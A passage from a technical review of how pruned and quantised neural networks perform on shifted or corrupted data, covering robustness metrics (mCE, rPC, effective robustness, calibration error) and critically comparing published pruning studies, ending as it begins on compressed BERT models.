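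For each split, they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on the training group and the other, which they call the oracle, on the group that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy answered each test prompt better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The MAUVE scores in the table measure the overlap between two sets of texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

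| Split by | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate is 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum describe as a large performance drop. This rate measures how often one copy loses to the other on the same prompts, not how far accuracy falls, so a copy that is slightly worse every time would lose every comparison. On the time splits, wins and losses add up to 81%, and the rest are ties. Two equally good models would therefore each lose about 41% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is a small deficit.

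MAUVE does not explain the differences between the rows either. Prompts differ more across time than across user groups, yet the loss rate for user groups is twice as high. One likely reason is that the oracle in a time split trains on all months up to the test month, including the months the other copy trains on, so the two copies learn from similar data. One of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, even though Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, so language may also affect the loss rates in the splits by place.

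LENS compares fine-tuned models, none of them compressed, but its splits would suit a test of compression. An evaluator could take calibration data from one group, then run the baseline and the compressed model on new prompts from that group and from another. If compression is sensitive to the shift, the two models' outputs should differ more often on the group not used for calibration.

### When the training data are unknown

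A shift is a difference from the training data, so the same test can be shifted for one model and ordinary for another. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale collections, because pictures from the web already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. A high score may mean that the model copes well with new conditions, or only that its training data included similar images. The paper introduces six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on them, so if the distortions are as new as intended, familiarity cannot explain all of the recent progress.

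Tests on new domains have a similar problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined the standard tests with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and reported that the supposedly different domains within each test lie close together. CLIP also scores highly on these tests without further training, possibly because its training data already included such pictures.

Perplexity does not reliably detect unfamiliar text. In LENS, it differed little between the shifted splits and random ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity.

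The problem is less serious when comparing a compressed model with its baseline, because both usually start from the same training. An evaluator can also find out what data the compression used. A set of legal questions is shifted relative to calibration data from Wikipedia, whatever the original developer trained on. This is a narrower claim than "unfamiliar to the model", but the evaluator can check it.

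### Keeping the test shift out of the compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Michaelis and colleagues adopted the same rule for object detection. Training on the test corruptions can make a score overstate robustness, because a network can learn to handle one corruption without getting better at others. Earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that the benefit of training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four other corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (which imitates rain or mud on a lens) and changes in colour saturation.

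Compression creates several more ways for the test shift to leak into training. The most obvious is retraining after pruning, which often includes augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). In Hendrycks and Dietterich's experiments, adding stylised images to the training of an uncompressed ResNet-50 lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. If an engineer retrained a pruned model this way and compared it with a baseline that had no such training, any gain from the augmentation would look like a gain from pruning. Giving the baseline the same extra training prevents this.

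It can be hard to tell which corruptions a model was trained on. Cygert and Czyżewski trained some of their detectors with random noise, blur and colour changes, and described the weather and digital corruptions as unseen. But the colour changes included brightness and contrast, which both belong to their weather group. Part of the improvement they report on weather corruptions may therefore come from training on brightness and contrast changes.

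Calibration data need the same care, although the rules for ImageNet-C do not mention them. If the inputs used to set the activation range in static quantisation include foggy pictures, the range will suit fog. That is sensible for a developer who expects fog, but a test on foggy pictures then measures performance only in conditions the developer planned for.

Choosing between finished models can also leak information from the test set. Da Silva and colleagues selected their best combinations of compression methods partly by their scores on the test corruptions. The resulting bias is probably small because there are so many images, but the four validation corruptions are meant for making such choices.

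### Error ratios and average performance

Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, and r for a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error for one corruption as

CE(c) = Σ_s E(f, c, s) / Σ_s E(r, c, s)

with the sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. Dividing by the reference model's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an older and much weaker network, as the reference, but they note that any other would do.

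Da Silva and colleagues used the uncompressed version of each model as the baseline instead of AlexNet, so a score above 100 means that compression made the model worse on corrupted images. This baseline is more useful for studying compression, but it makes the two kinds of score easy to confuse. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7 in the first study, meaning it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. The best compressed ResNet-50 in the second study also scores 76.7, but on a different test set and relative to its own uncompressed version.

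That compressed ResNet-50 is the one that also beat its baseline on clean images, where its errors fell by a larger proportion than on the corrupted ones. A low corruption error can thus come from a generally better model. The relative corruption error looks only at the extra errors that the corruption causes:

relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σ_s [E(r, c, s) − E(r, clean)]

The brackets in the original formula are ambiguous, but the published scores only make sense if the clean error is subtracted at every severity. The average over corruptions is the relative mCE. With AlexNet as the reference, ResNet-50 scores 105.0. It makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from clean to corrupted images.

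Michaelis and colleagues average performance instead of errors, and need no reference model. With P(c, s) as the score on corruption c at severity s,

mean performance under corruption: mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

relative performance under corruption: rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The performance measure P is accuracy for classification and average precision for detection. "Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection" ranks models by mPC, their mean performance on corrupted images, and recommends also reporting the clean score and rPC, which is mPC divided by the clean score. One of its results shows why rPC is not enough by itself. Training a detector only on stylised images raised its rPC on COCO, a standard detection test, from 50.2% to 65.6%, but its mPC fell from 18.2 to 14.1. The ratio rose because the clean score fell proportionally more, from 36.3 to 21.5.

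Accuracy relative to the baseline is the simplest comparison:

shifted accuracy retained = A(compressed, shifted) / A(baseline, shifted)

Taori and colleagues subtract instead of dividing, and call the difference relative robustness. Despite the similar name, this measure is unrelated to relative corruption error.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models generally do better on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better than its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They plotted clean against shifted accuracy for 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the points lay close to a line, provided that both axes used the logit scale, logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)). This scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy β for any clean accuracy:

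logit(β) = w × logit(clean accuracy) + b

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β

A model on the line relating ordinary models' clean and shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of zero. A positive value means it does better on the shifted data than an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and well for ObjectNet (0.95), but less well for one set of video frames (0.83). Across 204 models, most methods meant to add robustness gave little or none on newly collected images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its gains were small and inconsistent.

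Taori and colleagues warned that a model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy on shifted data falls. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks scored on average 6.7 points higher than predicted from their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. Their clean accuracy had also fallen, which lowered the prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method has to improve both effective robustness and relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the original model.

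A later objection is that the choice of clean test set can change which models seem more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web images. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. In each case, the models trained on other data scored low on the clean test, which lowered the score predicted for them on shifted data and made them look more robust by comparison.

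Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from two clean tests at once, one for each source of training data:

logit(β) = w₁ × logit(clean accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(clean accuracy 2) + b

On CIFAR-10.2, a small-image test, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same bias can arise in compression. Suppose the baseline was trained on web images and an engineer retrains the pruned copy on ImageNet. If the clean test also comes from ImageNet, the baseline is judged against a lower standard, and the pruned model will seem to have lost more robustness than it has.

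*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows through theory and experiments that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant input features, can break or even reverse the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. When the relation reverses, models that are more accurate on clean data do worse on shifted data, and scoring a model by its difference from a rising line is meaningless. An evaluator therefore has to plot the reference models before relying on that score.

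### One pruned model, several verdicts

In an invented example, a baseline scores 76% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones, and its pruned version scores 70% and 36%. In the table, the corrupted images are a single condition and the baseline is the reference model.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Pruned model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in shifted accuracy | 36 − 40 | −4 points | worse |
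| Shifted accuracy retained | 36 / 40 | 90% | worse |
| Corruption error | 64 / 60 | 107% | worse |
| Relative corruption error | (64 − 30) / (60 − 24) | 94% | better |
| Relative performance (rPC) | 36/70 against 40/76 | 51.4% against 52.6% | slightly worse |
| Effective robustness | 36 − 32.9 | +3.1 points | better |

Calculating effective robustness requires a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. The example assumes a line that passes through the baseline with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, which means that the odds of a right answer change by the same factor on both tests. Pruning lowers the clean odds from 76/24 = 3.17 to 70/30 = 2.33, a factor of 0.74. The baseline's shifted odds are 40/60 = 0.67, and multiplying them by 0.74 gives 0.49, or an accuracy of 32.9%. The pruned model reaches 36%, which is 3.1 points above the prediction.

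Effective robustness depends heavily on the assumed slope. It would be +6.3 points with a slope of 1.5 and −0.4 with a slope of 0.5. Two models are not enough to determine the slope, so an evaluator has to fit it to many ordinary models on the same pair of tests. Drawing the line through the baseline is another assumption, since a real baseline may lie above or below the trend.

Relative corruption error and rPC disagree here because the first uses the difference between clean and corrupted scores and the second uses their ratio. The pruned model loses 34 points on corrupted images and the baseline loses 36, but the pruned model's clean score is lower, so it loses a larger share of that score.

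The shifted accuracies are the relevant figures for choosing a model for a camera that will work in these conditions, and the baseline's is higher, at 40% against 36%. Corruption error against the baseline measures how many more mistakes the compression will cause in those conditions, which is 7% more in this case. Relative corruption error and rPC measure how steeply a model's performance falls between clean and shifted data, and they can make a model that was poor from the start look good. Effective robustness is useful for studying whether pruning affects robustness beyond lowering accuracy in general, but it can't justify installing a model that is worse on both tests.

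None of these scores measures agreement with the baseline, for which an evaluator still has to count answer flips.

### What an average over corruptions hides

An average loss of 4 points over 15 corruptions could come from losing 4 points on each, or from losing 20 points on each of the three noise corruptions and none on the other twelve. A model with the second pattern might be fine in a well-lit warehouse but unsafe for a camera that works in the dark, where sensor noise is common.

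Mean corruption error also gives more weight to new mistakes on corruptions where the baseline makes fewer errors. If compression raises the error rate from the baseline's 30% to 36% on brightened images, the corruption error is 120%, but if it raises the rate from 80% to 86% on noisy images, the corruption error is 107.5%.

Each severity also needs separate results, because most of the difference between the compressed and uncompressed models can lie in the middle of the range. Both may do nearly as well at the lowest severity as on clean images, and both may fail completely at the highest. The uncompressed Cityscapes detector that Cygert and Czyżewski used already had an average precision of 0.0 under noise at medium severity. Pruning could not lower that score, so a comparison under those conditions could not reveal any harm.

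Weighting all corruptions equally rarely matches real use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights all 15 equally. A harbour camera, for example, is exposed to fog more often than zoom blur. Its owner can reweight the scores to reflect this only if the evaluator has published the score for each corruption and severity.

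### Confidence calibration under shift

Many systems act on a model's stated probability as well as its answer, for example by passing uncertain cases to a person. Accuracy does not show whether these probabilities are still trustworthy after compression. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, used for pruned image models. The evaluator sorts the test items into bins by the model's confidence in its answer, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

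ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − average confidence_m |

where n_m is the number of items in bin m and N is the total. Zero means that the two match in every bin. In this invented example, a model classifies 100 clean and 100 foggy images, and all its confidences happen to fall into two bins.

| Confidence | Clean: images | Clean: right | Foggy: images | Foggy: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 76 (95%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
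| 0.60 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 on clean images and 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175 on foggy ones. In fog, the model's average confidence falls from 88% to 77.5%, but its accuracy falls further, from 86% to 60%. If the system accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 5% to 20%.

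An evaluator should calculate ECE separately for each condition, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin when conditions are pooled. Suppose that 100 clean and 100 foggy images all have a confidence of 80%, and that the model is right on 90% of the clean ones and 70% of the foggy ones. ECE is 0.10 for each set but zero for the two combined. ECE also doesn't measure how useful the answers are, so a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 50% gets a perfect score of zero.

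Mitra and colleagues report that pruning improved calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images but made no difference to it on corrupted ones. Some of the improvement may come from the retraining included in their pruning procedure. A developer who tested such a model only on clean images would find it better calibrated than the baseline and might relax the confidence threshold, but the advantage would not carry over to corrupted images.

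## Pruned and quantised image models on shifted data

Studies of compressed image networks on shifted data disagree. Some report that pruning makes a network fragile on corrupted images even when its clean accuracy has barely changed, while others report no harm or even an improvement. The studies discussed here date from 2019 to 2024 and used convolutional (filter-based) networks. None tested a vision transformer, the design behind many newer image models, so their figures are partly out of date. The reasons for their disagreement still matter for any comparison between a pruned network and its baseline.

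### Pruned networks and noisy pictures

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with gradual magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero in steps during training. They trained 30 networks from random initial weights at each level of pruning, so each pruned network was trained separately rather than cut down from a particular baseline. The table gives the accuracy (%) on clean images and under six of the ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over severities.

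| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Change at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68 | 75.02 | 72.60 | −4.08 |
| Brightness | 69.49 | 67.50 | 64.12 | −5.37 |
| Fog | 56.21 | 54.46 | 50.36 | −5.85 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.89 | 38.75 | 36.87 | −4.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 42.01 | 32.88 | −12.55 |
| Shot noise | 43.82 | 39.88 | 30.80 | −13.02 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 37.91 | 25.29 | −16.94 |

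Hooker and colleagues divide each accuracy loss from pruning by the unpruned network's accuracy under the same corruption, and conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. By that measure, accuracy under impulse noise falls by 40% at the highest level of pruning. (They attribute the 40% to shot noise in the text, but it is the figure for impulse noise in their detailed results.) This division makes the loss look worse under every difficult corruption, because 4 points are a larger share of 41% than of 77%. In percentage points, pruning lowers accuracy by between 4.0 and 6.0 points under the nine listed corruptions other than noise, not much more than the 4.1 points lost on clean images.

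A rough check is to assume that pruning changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every kind of image. At 90% pruning, that factor is 0.81 on clean images. Using it predicts the pruned network's accuracy to within about 1.1 points on each of the nine corruptions other than noise, but overestimates accuracy by 7 to 8 points on Gaussian and shot noise and by nearly 12 on impulse noise. These results are therefore good evidence that heavy pruning makes a network sensitive to noise, but weak evidence that it makes a network fragile in general.

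Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%. They report this as a 60% loss, but it is a drop from 67 correct images to 27 out of 7,500. Because of how the test's makers selected its photographs, an unpruned ResNet-50 already scores close to zero, so its accuracy could fall only slightly. Top-five accuracy, the share of images with the right answer among the model's top five guesses, had more room to fall and dropped from 7.56% to 4.47%.

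### Images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree

In the same study, Hooker and colleagues looked for the individual clean images that compression affects. For each image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks with the most common answer among the 30 compressed ones. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE). Finding PIEs requires no labels. The researchers also tested which of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average class.

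| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | PIEs among 50,000 images | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 2,193 | 144 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46 | 2,093 | 119 |

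Going from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point should change very few answers, yet the 16-bit version has 2,019 PIEs. Hooker and colleagues say they trained a separate group of networks for each compression method, and two such groups would disagree on some borderline images even without compression. If that accounts for most of the 2,019, then 30% pruning and both 8-bit versions are close to the level expected without compression, and only the heavier pruning clearly exceeds it. The class counts need the same caution, because about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a change by chance at the 5% significance threshold they used.

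PIEs are hard even for an unpruned network, which correctly classified 39.81% of the PIEs found at 90% pruning, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. This fits the explanation that answers change where margins are small. When 85 volunteers inspected 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs, they judged that 43.55% of the PIEs required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the other images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the PIEs and 8.90% of the others. When the label is wrong, a changed answer may be no worse than the old one.

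The volunteers found visible corruption, such as blur or pixelation, about equally often in PIEs (13.72%) and other images (14.37%). The images that pruning affects in a clean test set are thus mostly ambiguous rather than corrupted, so testing on them can't replace a test on corrupted images.

### How much of a network can go

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) examines how far a network can be pruned before its error rises noticeably, and whether that depends on the test data. The prune potential is the largest share of weights that can be removed while the error stays within 0.5 percentage points of the unpruned network's error on the same data. Suppose a network has an error of 8.0% on clean images, and copies with 50%, 70% and 90% of the weights removed have errors of 8.1%, 8.4% and 9.2%. Its prune potential on clean images is then 70%. If the same four networks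 have errors of 20.0%, 20.3%, 21.5% and 24.0% on foggy images, the prune potential in fog is only 50%.

Each network was fully trained, then some of its weights or filters were removed and it was retrained for as long as the original training. The pruning and retraining were then repeated. The corruption tests used severity 3 of 5. The table gives prune potentials in per cent.

| Network | Training data | Parts removed | Clean images | Average over corruptions |
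|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | weights | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | filters | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | weights | 85.8 | 63.6 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | filters | 13.7 | 13.5 |

On clean images, VGG16 and WRN16-8, a network with unusually wide layers, both stay within tolerance with 98% of their weights removed. On corrupted images, WRN16-8 is still within tolerance at almost that level of pruning but VGG16 is not, a difference that testing only on clean images would miss.

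As in the ImageNet experiments, noise was the most harmful corruption. The ResNet20's prune potential was almost zero under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, while the results under JPEG compression were similar to those on clean images.

A prune potential of zero can reflect a small loss of accuracy, since a network that loses 0.6 points at every level of pruning gets the same score as one that loses 10. Accuracy on noisy images also varied more between training runs, and a run can miss a 0.5-point tolerance by chance. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore also measured excess error, the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. Averaged over all corruptions, this rise was up to about 2 points larger for a ResNet20 with pruned weights than for the unpruned network, and up to about 3 points larger with pruned filters.

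The same study also measured how often pruned networks and their unpruned baselines gave the same label to test images with added random noise. A pruned network agreed with its baseline more often than a separately trained, unpruned network did, although agreement fell as pruning increased. A pruned network can thus closely resemble its baseline and still lose more accuracy on noisy images.

Liebenwein and colleagues advise engineers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use. That is stricter than their results require, given how well the WRN16-8 did, but an engineer can't know in advance whether their network will do as well.

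### Detectors for street scenes

Object detectors show the same weakness to noise. Cygert and Czyżewski pruned detectors gradually during training and averaged the results of five runs for each. Removing 30% of the filters left average precision on clean Cityscapes street scenes at 0.352, the same as the baseline. On blurred images, average precision fell from 0.049 to 0.037, a relative loss of about a quarter, though the baseline was already almost useless on these images.

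The detectors trained with added noise, blur and colour changes give a better test of pruning. Both the baseline and the pruned versions were trained this way, which raised the baseline's score on noisy images to 0.194, high enough that a loss from pruning could show.

| Test images | Baseline | 70% of filters removed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.367 | 0.324 | 12% |
| Blur | 0.126 | 0.113 | 10% |
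| Weather | 0.258 | 0.221 | 14% |
| Digital | 0.271 | 0.232 | 14% |
| Noise | 0.194 | 0.103 | 47% |

Pruning nearly halved these detectors' scores on noisy images, even though they had been trained with noise. On the other corruptions, their scores fell about as much as on clean images.

Pruning did less harm on night-time images than on artificially noisy ones. Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime scenes from EuroCity Persons and tested them by day and by night. When the detectors were trained without image augmentation, removing 70% of the filters worsened the detection score by 0.037 by day and 0.052 at night. With augmentation, the score worsened by 0.038 in both conditions. A test on artificial noise alone would have overestimated the harm from pruning these detectors for use at night, although a camera with a noisier sensor might give a different result.

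Pruning also lowered detection scores much more for some kinds of object than for others. In the Cityscapes detectors trained with the image changes, removing 70% of the filters lowered the score for cars, the most common object, from 0.577 to 0.559, and the score for trains, which are rare, from 0.222 to 0.100. Giving rare classes more weight during training raised the pruned detector's score for trains to 0.184. A change in the mix of objects, such as moving the detector to a city with many trams, could therefore reveal a loss that is not visible in the average score.

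### Pruning that did no harm, or helped

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that the earlier bad results came from unsuitable pruning methods and from starting with networks that were too small. They compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10, using five kinds of network and five pruning levels from 50% to 95%, with five training runs for each combination.

Two of the methods are traditional. One, fine-tuning, prunes the network once, after training, and then trains it a little further. The other, gradual magnitude pruning, is the method Hooker and colleagues used.

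The other four are based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Weight rewinding searches for this subnetwork in rounds. It trains the network fully, removes a fifth of the remaining weights, resets the others to the values they had early in training, and trains again. Learning-rate rewinding does the same but keeps the trained values and resets only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps and shrinks during training.

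Edgepopup and biprop never train the weights. They start from random values and learn only which weights to keep. In these experiments, each surviving weight could take only one of two values.

The table gives ResNet-18 accuracies, in per cent, from the paper's *Supplementary Material* for networks trained without special augmentation. The last three columns are averages over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

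| Method | Clean, 95% pruned | Corrupted, 80% pruned | Corrupted, 90% pruned | Corrupted, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 95.1 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 93.9 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| Edgepopup | 94.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
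| Biprop | 93.8 | 76.1 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Learning-rate rewinding beat the unpruned network on both clean and corrupted images, even with 95% of the weights removed. Edgepopup had the largest gain, 3 points at 80% pruning, but that gain disappeared by 95%. Of the two traditional methods, fine-tuning lost 5.7 points on corrupted images at 95% pruning, while gradual pruning lost only 0.7.

Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of many frequencies to the test images to check that the gains didn't depend on the 15 standard corruptions. For a smaller network pruned to 80%, edgepopup and biprop reduced errors at nearly all frequencies. Rewinding helped mildly to moderately over much of the range, and the traditional methods raised the error by up to 10 points at some frequencies.

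The claimed memory savings are less well supported. The supplement lists a biprop network with 95% of its weights removed at 0.56 megabits, compared with 358 megabits for the unpruned network. The smaller figure includes one bit for each remaining weight but omits the positions of those weights, which the software also has to record.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also combined up to six pruned networks into one system, which set a record on CIFAR-10-C at the time. With learning-rate rewinding, six ResNet-18 networks at 95% pruning scored 92.0% on corrupted images and took up 107 megabits, compared with 89.2% and 358 megabits for the best single unpruned ResNet-18. Much of this gain may come from averaging several networks, which also helps unpruned ones. Running six networks also takes more computation than one would expect from their memory use.

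Mitra and colleagues used ordinary pruning after training and reached a similar conclusion to Diffenderfer and colleagues. They removed between 10% and 70% of the weights, filters or channels from VGG and ResNet networks, trained the networks for 40 more epochs (passes through the training data), and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on corrupted images stayed level or improved in five of the six combinations of network and method. In the sixth, a ResNet-164 with pruned channels, accuracy began to fall when about 60% of the channels were removed.

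The effect of pruning on confidence calibration depended on whether it removed individual weights or whole filters or channels. On clean images, pruning weights reduced calibration error at every level up to 70%. Pruning filters or channels kept the error the same or lowered it up to 40–50%, but raised it slightly beyond that. Image corruption had a much larger effect than pruning, raising calibration error by more than 400% at the most severe level.

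### Quantised image models

There is less evidence on quantised networks. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, and their clean-image results support this, but they ran only the pruned networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. Their 8-bit fixed-point version would have been interesting to test on these datasets, because they calibrated it on only the first 100 training images, and noisy inputs might exceed the resulting range.

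In Shen and colleagues' comparison on office objects, 8-bit networks did better than pruned ones. Only the 8-bit networks kept their pretrained weights, so the result may be due more to those weights than to any advantage of quantisation over pruning. The comparison also doesn't show how 4-bit networks would perform, and their rounding errors are much larger.

### What could explain the conflict

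**The amount of pruning** explains part of the difference between studies. Within nearly every study, with the network and method held fixed, more pruning did more damage on shifted data. Mitra and colleagues found no harm, but they stopped at 70%. Their result is consistent with the experiments by Diffenderfer and colleagues, where pruning with fine-tuning lowered accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.1 points at 80% and did serious damage only from 90% upwards.

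Pruning percentages can also refer to different parts of a network. When Mitra and colleagues pruned a ResNet-110 by 70%, they removed 70% of the filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages, so the whole network lost far less than 70% of its filters. Liebenwein and colleagues pruned filters throughout the network, so the two groups' percentages are not comparable.

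**Retraining** clearly matters, and the supplement to *A Winning Hand* partly separates its effects. The supplement changes fine-tuning step by step into learning-rate rewinding, always with 95% of the ResNet-18's weights removed. The training totals below are derived from its schedule.

| Procedure | Total training (epochs) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Prune once, fine-tune for 40 epochs | 200 | 68.0% |
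| Prune once, fine-tune for 148 epochs | 308 | 70.9% |
| Same, with the learning rate reset | 308 | 72.6% |
| Prune in 4 rounds, reset each time | 752 | at least 75% |
| Prune in 13 rounds, reset each time | 2,084 | at least 75% |

Longer fine-tuning added 2.9 points and resetting the learning rate added another 1.7, with the same amount of pruning. The experiment can't isolate the cause of the last step, because pruning in more rounds also means more training. The unpruned network trained for 160 epochs. Training an unpruned network for the same 2,084 epochs with repeated resets would show whether pruning itself improved robustness, but the supplement reports no such control. The unpruned ResNet-18 also used a slightly different version of the architecture from the networks pruned by rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they chose it because it performed better, so the mismatch may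 have understated the gain from rewinding.

Extra training can't fully explain this, though. Liebenwein and colleagues also retrained for a full schedule after every round, and their pruned ResNet20 still lost accuracy on noisy images.

In *A Winning Hand*, by Diffenderfer and colleagues, the same network reached between 68.0% and 75.6% at the same level of pruning, depending on the pruning method. The method explains less of the disagreement between studies. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned the smallest weights, they kept the trained values of the rest and repeated the original learning-rate schedule. This is essentially learning-rate rewinding, the method that did best on both clean and corrupted images in *A Winning Hand*. Similarly, gradual magnitude pruning did little harm on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points under impulse noise on ImageNet.

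The supplement attributes the poor results that Liebenwein and colleagues reported to the small size of their networks. The good result for the wide WRN16-8 supports this, but VGG16 is also large and its prune potential fell by 17 points. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, so the same network has less capacity to spare on it, which could explain the different results for gradual pruning. Both explanations are plausible, but the network, data and training all differed between the studies.

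Augmentation has a larger effect than pruning. The comparison is fair here because Diffenderfer and colleagues used the same augmentation for pruned and unpruned networks. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the unpruned ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. With AugMix and 95% pruning, the network reached 85.4% with fine-tuning and 89.6% with learning-rate rewinding. AugMix thus reduced the accuracy lost when pruning with fine-tuning from 5.7 points to 3.8.

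Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the test corruptions to training and retraining. The ResNet20 could then lose around 85% of its weights and stay within the tolerance on the kinds of image it had trained on. It still tolerated much less pruning on some of the corruptions held back for testing. They warn that even this test was lenient, because the training corruptions included examples of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, so none of the held-back corruptions was entirely new.

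**The choice of score** can change whether a pruned network counts as robust. The ResNet-18 in the supplement, pruned by about 90% with weight rewinding, had a slightly higher average accuracy on corrupted images than the unpruned network. It did better on 12 of the 15 corruptions but worse on all three kinds of noise, by 1.0 points for Gaussian, 0.7 for shot and 0.8 for impulse noise. It is therefore more robust than its baseline on average, but fails on noise if the tolerance is 0.5 points for each corruption. The averages that Mitra and colleagues report for each severity could hide the same pattern.

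## Compressed language models outside their usual tests

Papers on compressed language models use "robustness" for two different comparisons. In one, the task stays the same but the inputs change, as when a question is asked in Swahili instead of English. This is a data shift, like adding fog to a photograph. In the other, the task itself changes or gets harder, as when a model that does well on multiple-choice questions has to write out solutions to mathematics problems. Both matter to users, but a drop in performance on a harder task doesn't show that the compressed model handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

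### Shortcuts in compressed BERT models

Some of the clearest evidence on data shift comes from small, older models. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT-base, an early transformer with 109 million weights. They trained each version on several tasks, including MNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs for the same task.

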